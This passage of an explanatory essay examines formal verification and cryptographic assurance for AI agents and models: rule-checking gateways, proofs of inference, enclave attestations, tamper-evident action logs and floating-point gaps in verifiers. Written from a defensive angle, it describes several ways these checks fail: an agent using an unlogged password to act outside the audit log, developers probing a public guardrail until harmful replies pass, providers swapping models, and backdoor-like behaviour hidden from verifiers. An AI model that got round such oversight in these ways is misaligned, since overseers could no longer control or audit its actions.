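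A separate proof would also add little for a rule like the capital limit. Once the gateway has the number of shares and the price, a correct program can reliably check the order by multiplying them and comparing the result with the limit. Proofs are more useful when some values are unknown. Before deployment, for example, the firm might want to know whether any combination of permitted orders could exceed the limit. This can be much harder than checking one order, because the formula may multiply two unknowns, the number of shares and the price, and solvers can't always solve such formulas.

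Under the protocol, the system also blocks an order and records it as refuted if the kernel can't confirm that it complies with the rule. Blocking is the safe choice, but the record may be wrong, because an attempted proof can fail even when the order complies. An auditor who relied on the log could mistake a technical failure for an attempted violation.

### Programs and answers that come with a proof

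The idea that whoever wants to act should supply the proof goes back to proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997. He wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program at full speed without risk. The method works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only their own memory.
2. A tool scans the program and works out a condition that guarantees compliance. If the program reads entry number i from a list of ten, the condition might be that i is always between 0 and 9 at that point.
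3. The producer proves the condition and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The recipient works out the condition again from the program it received, checks the proof, and then runs the program without any further safety checks.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer or know how the producer found the proof. If someone tampers with the program, the recipient will usually derive a different condition, which the proof no longer matches. If the proof still matches, the altered program also complies with the policy. The producer does the difficult work of finding the proof only once, however many times the recipient runs the program.

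In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend this from programs to the individual answers of an AI system. In their method, proof-carrying output, an authority such as a tax office publishes a condition φ(x, y) on the signed inputs x and the answer y. A computer must always be able to decide whether the condition holds. For a tax return, x could be a person's wage statements and y the tax they owe, and φ would require y to follow from x under the tax rules. The AI system returns y with a proof, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer.

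The user then records the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checking program in a ledger that nobody can alter. The entry reveals nothing until the user opens it for an audit. The user can't later deny having received the answer or pretend to have checked a different one. An ordinary proof doesn't show when someone checked it or whether they did so before acting.

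Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculation, autonomous driving and the transparency of recommendations. They exclude ordinary prose from the method, which also does not check whether the inputs are authentic or whether φ is the right condition. For example, if an employer signs a wage statement that lists the wrong salary, the system can calculate the wrong tax and still produce a valid proof.

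### Checking what an agent writes

Agents also give advice, and a customer may act on a wrong answer about a refund or an insurance claim. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a service for checking such answers. A company uploads a document with its rules, and a language model extracts formal rules and variables from it. The company then reviews the formal rules, using a report that links each one to the sentences it came from, and tests them with sample questions and answers.

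At runtime, a language model translates the user's question and the agent's reply into logic, and a solver checks them against the rules. The solver is cvc5, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. Suppose employees qualify for parental leave exactly when they work full-time and have been with the company for at least 12 months. If the agent tells an employee that they qualify, the result depends on what the employee has said. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists four main results, which differ in whether the agent's claim and its opposite are compatible with the rules and the facts.

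| Facts from the employee | Could the claim be true? | Could it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 14 months | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full-time, 6 months | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Full-time, length of service not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| 14 months in one sentence, 6 months in another | No | No | Impossible |

The last result needs its own category because anything follows from a contradiction. Without that category, the solver could prove both that the employee qualifies and that they don't.

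When AWS made the service generally available in 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", which suggests a best case rather than an average. The figure must also depend heavily on the test questions, because most errors probably come from the language model's translation rather than the solver. A company with vaguely worded rules could get much worse results, and AWS recommends that customers test each policy for translation errors. Even at 99% accuracy, a service that checks 10,000 replies a day would give about 100 wrong verdicts.

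The checks are also slower than evaluating a rule for a tool call. AWS warns that they add to the response time, and that the delay grows with the number of variables. They work only on complete replies, so a company that wants to check an answer first can't let the agent display it word by word. A 200-token reply takes about 5 seconds to finish at the slowest pace MLCommons allows in its benchmark, and the check can begin only after that. If the rules are too complex or involve difficult arithmetic, the service may return no verdict.

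A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables express. AWS gives the example of a student who writes that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules allow late homework with a doctor's note but have no variable for whether the note is genuine, the service may find the statement valid. The service reports its result to the company's application but never blocks a reply. The application can then show the reply, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

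### Long tasks and AWS Greenlight

AWS applied similar methods to tool calls in Greenlight, a service it launched as a preview on 1 December 2026. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, on why the service is needed. He said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The exact result is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%. The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task and that errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks will finish without any.

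A gateway can improve these odds only by blocking errors that break a rule. Suppose that four out of five errors do, that the gateway blocks them all, and that the agent then always finds a permitted way to continue. The remaining error rate is 0.02% per step, which gives the agent an 82% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If the agent can't find another way after a blocked call, the firm avoids the damage but the task remains unfinished.

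*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that denies agents access to all tools and network addresses unless the company allows them. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, and automated reasoning then flags conflicts between the rules. The company can see which of the recorded calls a rule would have blocked before approving it. The gateway that enforces the rules runs outside the agent, so an instruction that misleads the agent doesn't change what the gateway allows.

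Greenlight's main advance over AWS's earlier gateway is that it can check sequences of calls. According to the analyst Frank Dickson, cited by CBINEWS, rules can depend on what has already happened during a task, and a solver searches every possible order of calls for one that breaks a rule. This matters because two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and email anyone could leak data.

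An agent with 20 tools can make ten calls in about ten trillion different sequences. That is far too many to test, but a solver doesn't have to check each one. If the rule forbids outside emails after the agent has read a customer record, the solver only has to distinguish between sequences where the agent has read one and sequences where it hasn't. Before the agent reads a record, it has no customer data to leak. Afterwards, the gateway blocks every outside email. These two cases cover sequences of any length, provided that the rules identify every tool that returns customer data and the gateway tracks what the agent has read.

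The service's guarantee comes from a proof that covers all scenarios, and a company needs a new proof whenever it changes the rules or adds a tool. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that a rule shown to hold in one scenario holds in all of them, so companies need to test each rule only once. But a single scenario proves nothing about the others. Garman's statement that the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation may be true of the formal rule, but a language model drafted that rule from ordinary text and could have misread it. As Dickson points out, mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one.

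AWS's documentation lists the assumptions behind each result. The analysis assumes that tools' reports are accurate, so it wouldn't detect an identity check that wrongly returned "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. The analysis of an agent's access applies only to the gateway the company specifies, so the agent may still be able to reach another one. The analysis also leaves some questions undecided.

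### Should agents have to prove that their actions are safe?

In a 2025 article, *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer argued that agents should have to prove formally that their planned actions are safe before carrying them out. Such a proof can cover the whole plan, which is an advantage over checking each call separately. Suppose an agent has $1,000 for a trip. It buys a non-refundable flight for $700, and then the gateway blocks a $400 hotel because the total would exceed the budget. Both decisions follow the rule, but the traveller now has a flight and nowhere to stay. If the agent had been required to prove first that its plan included both bookings and stayed within the budget, it would have had to look for a cheaper combination before buying anything.

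Such proofs are harder to obtain when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The hotel might raise its price while the agent is paying for the flight, so the plan would have to include a step that prevents this, such as reserving a refundable room first. An agent investigating a software fault may not know its third step until it sees the result of the second. It could then prove only general limits in advance, for example that it will never delete a file.

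Another objection is that many harms break no formal rule. The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda, quoted by CBINEWS, notes that a finance department can set a maximum refund, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Similarly, an order for $8 million of shares in a company that is about to fail would pass the trading limit, because the rule restricts only how much the agent spends.

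Formal rules can still limit the damage from such mistakes without defining them. A correctly enforced daily spending limit of $9 million prevents the agent from spending more than a tenth of the firm's $90 million in one day, however badly it trades. If it may buy shares only with the firm's own cash, it also can't lose more than $9 million on that day's purchases. Denying every action that no rule allows also stops harmful actions that nobody anticipated, but it blocks unanticipated useful ones too. To address this, Greenlight proposes new rules based on what the agent recently tried to do, and people must decide whether each one is safe to approve.

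## Cryptographic proof that a stated model produced the output

A gateway can check what an agent does, but not which model is behind it. A user who queries a model over the internet gets only text back, and the provider may have substituted a cheaper model or cut the answer short. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two further risks: a routing service that swaps models to save money, and an attacker who alters the reply on its way to the user.

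A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model on an input) can expose such substitutions. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The proof then shows that the model with this fingerprint produced output y from input x. It doesn't show that y is correct or safe, so it would also succeed for the misread 30 km/h sign.

Anyone can download an open model and recalculate its fingerprint, but with a secret model, users can confirm only that the provider keeps using the model it committed to. That model may have been poor from the start.

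### From weights to a proof

The provider and the user go through four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights. It divides them into blocks and calculates a hash of each block, which is a short number that changes if the block changes. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until one number remains, and publishes that number.
2. It expresses the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. A matrix multiplication becomes a set of sums of products. For a curved function such as softmax, the provider lists all valid pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and has to prove that every pair the model used is in the table.
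3. It runs the model, records the intermediate values, and generates a proof that they satisfy all the equations.
4. The user checks the proof against the published fingerprint, the input and the output, without needing the weights.

The third step often relies on a method called sumcheck. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 5 and receives the inputs 2 and 4, and the provider claims that the weighted sum is 26. The line w(t) = 3 + 2t gives the two weights at t = 0 and t = 1, and x(t) = 2 + 2t gives the two inputs. The provider sends the product of the two lines, g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t². The user confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random t, such as 10, and confirms that g(10) = 506 equals w(10) × x(10) = 23 × 22. The provider also supplies evidence that the value 23 matches the committed weights.

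A provider who claims 27 has to send a different formula, such as 6 + 11t + 4t². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, but at t = 10 it gives 516 instead of 506. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a random t almost always exposes the false one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possible values. The method saves no work for two terms, but a sum of a million terms needs only about 20 such rounds. In practice, the provider derives each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the user doesn't have to take part and anyone can check the finished proof later.

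The example also shows why some proofs leak information. The value w(10) = 23 gives the user one equation in the two weights, and a second value at another t would let the user solve for both. A zero-knowledge proof masks these values with random numbers, so the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, so he recommends them for open models.

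The equations need whole numbers because ordinary inference rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The provider therefore has to serve a whole-number version of the model, and the proof applies to that version. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32.5 billion parameters, agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

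### What a proof costs

The table gives times and sizes from *Bionetta* (2025) for two image classifiers and from Solberg for language models. Bionetta is designed mainly for proofs on a user's own device. Solberg used one graphics processor for proving and one processor core for verification.

| Model | Input | Ordinary run | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 1 image | typically milliseconds | 14.1 s | 0.015 s | 0.88 KB |
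| MobileNetV2 (images) | 1 image | typically milliseconds | 24.5 s | 0.018 s | 0.88 KB |
| Qwen2.5-32B (language) | 4,096 tokens | 1.86 s | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-32B (language) | 16,384 tokens | 9.60 s | 397.5 s | 40.2 s | 345.7 MiB |

Other systems are faster for images. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkPyTorch proves a run of the image classifier VGG-16 in 2.2 seconds, compared with 88.3 seconds for the older zkCNN. A driving planner would still complete 22 cycles in 2.2 seconds.

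For the language model, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the ordinary run in tests where the model read a long prompt and wrote only 16 tokens. The ratio would be lower if the reply made up more of the total length, because the model writes much more slowly than it reads, while proof time depends almost entirely on total length. If 1,000 of the 4,096 tokens were the reply, the ordinary run would take roughly 38 seconds for a single user, and the proof would take only two to three times as long. This lower ratio understates the overhead of proving, because a provider would normally serve many users at once during those 38 seconds.

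Most of the proving time goes into accounting for every intermediate value. The proof for 4,096 tokens involves 108 billion table lookups. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds that the recorded values can exceed a graphics processor's memory, so the prover has to move them in and out or recalculate them.

Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve takes 223 seconds for a batch of 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens each, with a proof of about 18.8 MB per request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but by default each one checks only one token, the most likely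 one after the input. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the rule for when to stop.

Proving times have fallen quickly. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to generate a proof for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg's prover is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, partly because it runs on newer hardware and doesn't hide the weights.

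Such a proof still takes too long for a chat user who expects the first word within two seconds, but an auditor can ask for one later. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies. An auditor who demands proofs for 100 randomly chosen replies has a 99.4% chance of picking at least one that the provider can't prove. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof of 4,096 tokens, the audit would cost $6.40 in computing time. The audit works only if the provider must commit to its model before learning which replies the auditor will pick.

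*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster check that gives less certainty. The provider commits to all intermediate values but reveals only those along a few random paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification takes 12.44 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The revealed values and weights take up about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM's proof. A single check can miss a false value outside the revealed paths, so the method suits providers that face many checks and lose money when they fail one.

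Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's provider can also fabricate what a tool returned, which a proof of the language model's computation alone would not detect. If the agent searches the web for a share price and the provider inserts a false one, the proof would still be valid.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

Secure hardware avoids the cost of a proof by having a trusted platform vouch for the program. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer, often called an enclave, that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. It produces a signed statement, or attestation, as follows:

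1. The platform loads the program into the enclave and calculates a hash of its code, called the measurement.
2. The program runs and hashes the input and output together.
3. The platform signs a document that contains both hashes, with a key the operator can't access.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the published program, and compares the other hash with the input and output they saw.

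The model runs almost as usual, so the overhead can be small. In simulations with Nvidia's H100 processor, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) measured throughput at 99% of that of an ordinary centralised service.

But a valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key. The user has to trust the manufacturer or cloud provider that holds the keys, and the design of the enclave. Anyone who extracted a signing key could attest to any output, and the user's check would pass. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee for the H100. A dishonest operator may have the machine in its own building, where it could attempt such attacks. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* adds zero-knowledge proofs for randomly selected runs, in case an attacker learns secrets from side effects of the computation.

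### Proof-of-Guardrail

An attestation can also cover a safety program around the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) addresses the case of a developer who offers an agent online and claims to screen its replies with a guardrail, a program that blocks harmful messages or actions. Users normally cannot tell whether the developer really runs the guardrail.

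The design puts the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program inside an enclave. The platform measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent, whose instructions stay secret. All the agent's inputs, replies and tool calls pass through the wrapper. Each reply can come with a fresh attestation showing that the published guardrail ran when the agent produced that reply.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

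| Step | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Reply in the Llama Guard test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Reply in the Loki test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Creating the attestation | none | 98 ms | |
| Checking the attestation | none | 5 ms | |

If the steps run one after another, a reply screened by Llama Guard takes about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, which is tolerable in a chat. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave keeps its whole software environment in memory. Verification caught every simulated attack, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code and 100 altered replies.

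Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the attestation as a proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, so nearly half could have passed with a valid attestation. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test harmful replies against it until some get through. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice with a valid attestation.

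The design has two other gaps. If the agent can run its own commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so the paper suggests letting developers load only text instructions. In the experiments, the language models also ran outside the enclave, on other companies' servers, so the attestation covers how the wrapper calls them but not what those servers compute.

### Records that go by the name of proof

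Some 2026 proposals for agents use "proof" to mean a signed record of what a system authorised and did. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a typical design. A gateway signs each decision to allow or deny an action, a separate program carries out the allowed actions, and a recorder writes everything to a log. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so if someone later changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4. This makes the log tamper-evident, which means that people can still alter it but the alteration can be detected.

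A validator then checks that every action in the log has an earlier, signed permission that covers it and was still in force, that no action followed from a refusal, and that the chain of hashes is intact. In a prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to a batch of parallel ones. A log with eight entries took up about 1.1 KB. The log also stores the tools' replies, so an auditor can replay the task with the data the agent had at the time.

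Such a record can settle who is responsible after a loss. In the example of the trading firm whose price feed was stuck at $178 when the shares cost $200, the record could show that the agent requested 50,000 shares and that the gateway applied the current version of the limit, using a price of $178 to calculate the cost. The firm would then know that the feed was at fault, not the agent or the rule, and could show this to a regulator. But the record wouldn't recover the money, and it couldn't have revealed at the time that $178 was wrong.

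The strength of the evidence depends on who signed it. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, takes its name from proof-carrying code but acknowledges that its "proof" is a signed record rather than a logical derivation, and holds only as far as people trust the signer. If the gateway's owner controls all the keys, the owner can sign false entries. Publishing the latest hash somewhere outside the owner's control prevents the owner from rewriting older entries, but not from adding false ones.

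Permission for an action also doesn't show that the action took place. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence of authorisation from evidence of execution. Even with a signed approval for the 50,000 shares, the firm needs a confirmation from the exchange to show that the exchange received the order.

The hardest thing to establish is that the log is complete. The receipts in *CATP* (2026) bind one decision to the log up to that point, but they do not cover later entries or undisclosed logs. Rhodes and Kang have to assume that every action enters the log. To support this assumption, they give the passwords and keys for making changes only to the program that carries out approved actions. If the agent finds another working password, it can place an order that never appears in the log, and every check on the log will still pass.

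## From the mathematical network to the running program

A verifier usually proves a property of a mathematical network, which calculates with exact real numbers. But the decision comes from a program that rounds most results and adds numbers in whatever order suits the hardware, so the program can violate a property that the network satisfies. Engineers can change the arithmetic so that the two agree more closely, or they can try to prove properties of the program itself.

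### Why the order of addition matters

Double precision, the 64-bit floating-point format, can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. Just above that it can store only even numbers, so it cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. A computer that always rounds down stores 2⁵³. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that the result of a sum then depends on the order of its terms. Calculated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first step, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

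The result of a calculation also depends on its precision. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in 64-bit it gives 1, so a verifier that calculates in 64 bits may miss behavior that occurs when the network runs in 32.

The numbers in an ordinary network are much smaller, so rounding usually affects only the last few digits of a score. But each neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor divides such a sum among many small processing units and then combines their partial results. The order can change from one run to the next, so the same image can get slightly different scores on the same machine. The order can also depend on the software library and on how many images the program processes at once. *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, reports tests in which the order for one image differed from the order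 for a batch of ten, even with the same library on the same graphics processor.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and his colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it certifies a property only when the network satisfies it in exact arithmetic. A practically sound verifier certifies a property only when every output the deployed program could produce satisfies it. If the order of addition varies, one input can have several possible outputs, and the property has to hold for all of them.

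A careful range-tracking verifier rounds the low end of each range down and the high end up to account for its own rounding errors. The table shows its results for adding 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 in each of the three possible ways.

| Order of addition | Output of a program that rounds down | Range the verifier calculates in this order |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| (1 − 2⁵³) + 2⁵³ | 1 | 1 to 1 |
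| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 to 2 |

All three ranges contain the exact answer, 1, so the verifier is theoretically sound. Suppose the output must be at least 0.5. A verifier that uses the order in the first row proves this property, but a program that uses the order in the last row outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the hardware may add numbers in any order, every verifier that follows one particular order misses a possible output for some inputs. The verifier can get a safe lower bound by following the order that produces the program's lowest output, but that order is hard to find. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and sorting them from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result. The researchers suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard.

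More advanced methods don't solve the problem. A verifier that tracks linear formulas instead of ranges still has to evaluate them in some order, and for a simple sum of constants it does the same calculation as range tracking. Using exact arithmetic only in the verifier doesn't help either, because it proves a property of the exact network while the program still rounds.

The paper also shows that a network's designer can hide behaviour in it that verifiers can miss and that appears only in certain computing environments. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on such networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, for ten set-ups in total, and tested each set-up on 100 images of handwritten digits.

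All ten set-ups failed when the hidden behaviour depended on the precision. The researchers also built three networks whose behaviour depended on the order of addition. Every set-up succeeded on the easiest and failed on the hardest. Only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono succeeded on the middle one, which the researchers attributed to luck. The failures on the hardest network are weaker evidence, because its hidden behaviour didn't appear in any of the eight environments tested. The researchers argue that a verifier should account for that behaviour anyway, since it is very hard to work out which orders a complex system might use.

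Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had earlier found counterexamples to a verifier's proofs without using a specially designed network. They trained networks to be robust and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no image within a certain distance received a different label. They then took the image within that distance that came closest to changing the label and altered it by tiny random amounts until rounding error changed the label, producing a counterexample that MIPVerify had supposedly ruled out. They ran a separate search for each of several implementations of the same network, on CPUs and GPUs, because each implementation rounds differently.

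These counterexamples lie at the edge of what the verifier can prove, and a camera is unlikely to produce such an image by chance. Murray's tests with naturally trained networks, described earlier, also suggest that accidental failures are unlikely. For a company that trains its own network, rounding is probably a minor risk compared with an ordinary wrong label. The risk is serious for a company that relies on a verifier's approval to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

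### Making the arithmetic predictable

A verifier can allow for every order of addition at once by assuming the largest possible rounding error. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most roughly (n − 1) × u × S. S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values, and u is the largest relative error of a single addition, about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.006, which is far too small to overturn a score's lead of 0.5. But as with Murray's rounding allowance, the verifier will reject some robust inputs.

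Jia and Rinard suggest another solution, which is to use whole numbers. Suppose a program stores all weights and inputs as whole numbers of hundredths. Their products are then whole numbers of ten-thousandths, which the program can add exactly, in any order, as long as the total fits into the format. The program rounds only once, when it converts the total back to hundredths, and this changes the result by at most 0.005. The verifier can include this error in its bounds, and parallel hardware no longer causes variation.

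However, a whole-number network is a different network, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it. The two networks' outputs can differ noticeably, as they did for the language model in Solberg's cryptographic proofs. Developers have to verify the version they deploy and test whether it is still accurate enough.

Developers can also keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of every operation. Szász and colleagues show that range tracking is practically sound if it follows the program's order and uses the same precision and rounding rules. The proof then depends on details that developers often don't control. A new library version, a different graphics card or a larger batch could change the order and invalidate the proof. A carmaker that chooses its own chips and processes one image at a time could probably keep these details constant. This would be harder for a cloud service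 that runs on several kinds of hardware and groups its users' requests into batches.

### Verifying the network's code

Software verifiers avoid the mathematical network altogether and analyse the program, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested how well this works for neural networks. One of their examples is SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

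SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never gives a smaller result for a larger x. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is 0.93749994, which is lower. The error comes from the addition, where the exact sum is 16.00000286. 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, and the computer rounds the sum up to 16.00000381, so the program divides by a number that is slightly too large.

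Such a small error may have no effect on a decision, or it may grow as it passes through later layers. To find out, a verifier has to analyse the code of the whole network. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 C programs, ranging from single functions like SoftSign to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property, which is true for 450 of them and false for the other 462. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, for example because they had tested the simple functions on all of the about four billion possible 32-bit inputs.

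They then ran eight leading software verifiers. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for about 86%. Roughly one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The results hardly improved when the researchers supplied the code for functions such as the exponential, a possible source of difficulty because their exact rounding depends on the maths library.

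By comparison, the best neural network verifier solved 94% of the queries in the 2026 contest for such tools. The two figures come from different problems, but verification seems to become much harder when it has to include the program's arithmetic. The software tools may partly catch up, since most of them improved dramatically after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, and the new version has been part of the yearly software verification contest since its 2026 edition.

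### AI-written proofs about compiled code

The tools in that benchmark search for a proof automatically. For harder properties, experts used to write proofs by hand, which could take years. AI models can now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Compiled code is the instructions that the processor executes. A compiler produces it from programmers' source code, so a proof about compiled code also covers any mistakes the compiler made.

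The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned existing fuzz tests into properties to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try them all.

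The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points. People have to read the properties and the description of the processor, but not the proofs themselves, because the proof checker Rocq confirms every step.

EconoTimes sets out several limits of the proofs. They cover only the specified entry points, so the libraries may have bugs elsewhere. The programs run one step at a time, have a fixed amount of memory and contain all the code they need in a single file. They also run on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces different instructions, to which the proof doesn't apply. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way, and a proof about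 a corrected program doesn't protect anyone who still uses the old one.

Other teams soon published proofs for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux, from launch to exit. Leip explains that x86 is harder because even a simple program uses a standard library that picks highly optimised code for the processor it runs on. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while a RISC-V version from a simpler library has 14 and 4. The proof shows that every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way, but it allows for a crash before that. It assumes a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program.

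In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified code, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. They come to about 6.5 million lines, but people need to review only the roughly 26,000 lines that the proofs take on trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. A mistake in those lines could undermine the whole result. For instance, if the model describes an instruction incorrectly, the proofs may not hold for the real processor.

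Some AI-written proofs about software fall short of this level. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had an AI model formalise another piece of the company's software, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but stress that a checked proof covers only its model of the program and its specification. If the AI model omits a detail when it describes the program in Lean, the proof can succeed even though that detail causes a bug in the real program.

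### What a proof about the code can secure

Developers finish all these proofs before deployment, so the proofs don't delay any decisions. They are well suited to the small programs that check an AI system's decisions, such as proof checkers, gateways and the monitors in vehicles. Many of these programs run on ordinary processors without parallel hardware. A proof about Cedar's compiled code, for example, could replace the random tests that compare that code with the Lean model, and would also cover mistakes by the compiler.

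But the developers would have to prove that the gateway approves only requests that the rules allow, or that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Proving the absence of crashes is not enough, because a gateway could approve every request, or a checker could accept every proof, without ever crashing.

An inference library is the software that runs a neural network. Even a proof that it never crashes would be valuable, because a memory error might let an attacker overwrite the network's weights or take control of the computer. However, large networks usually run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at the same time and so make the order of addition unpredictable. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem and by Zellic and V12 cover only programs that run one step at a time, and all three projects have so far dealt only with ordinary processors.

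An inference library treats a network's weights as data, so even a complete proof of the library shows only that it correctly carries out the calculation the weights define. If the weights make the network classify a 30 km/h sign as 80, a fully verified library will still output 80. Ruling out this mistake requires proving a property of the network with those particular weights. A proof about the library can then help to show that the running program has the same property.

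## Whether the formal rule says what people meant

If a formal rule differs from what its owners meant, a system can be proved to follow the rule and still do the wrong thing. No further proof can rule this out, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, and the intention exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head.

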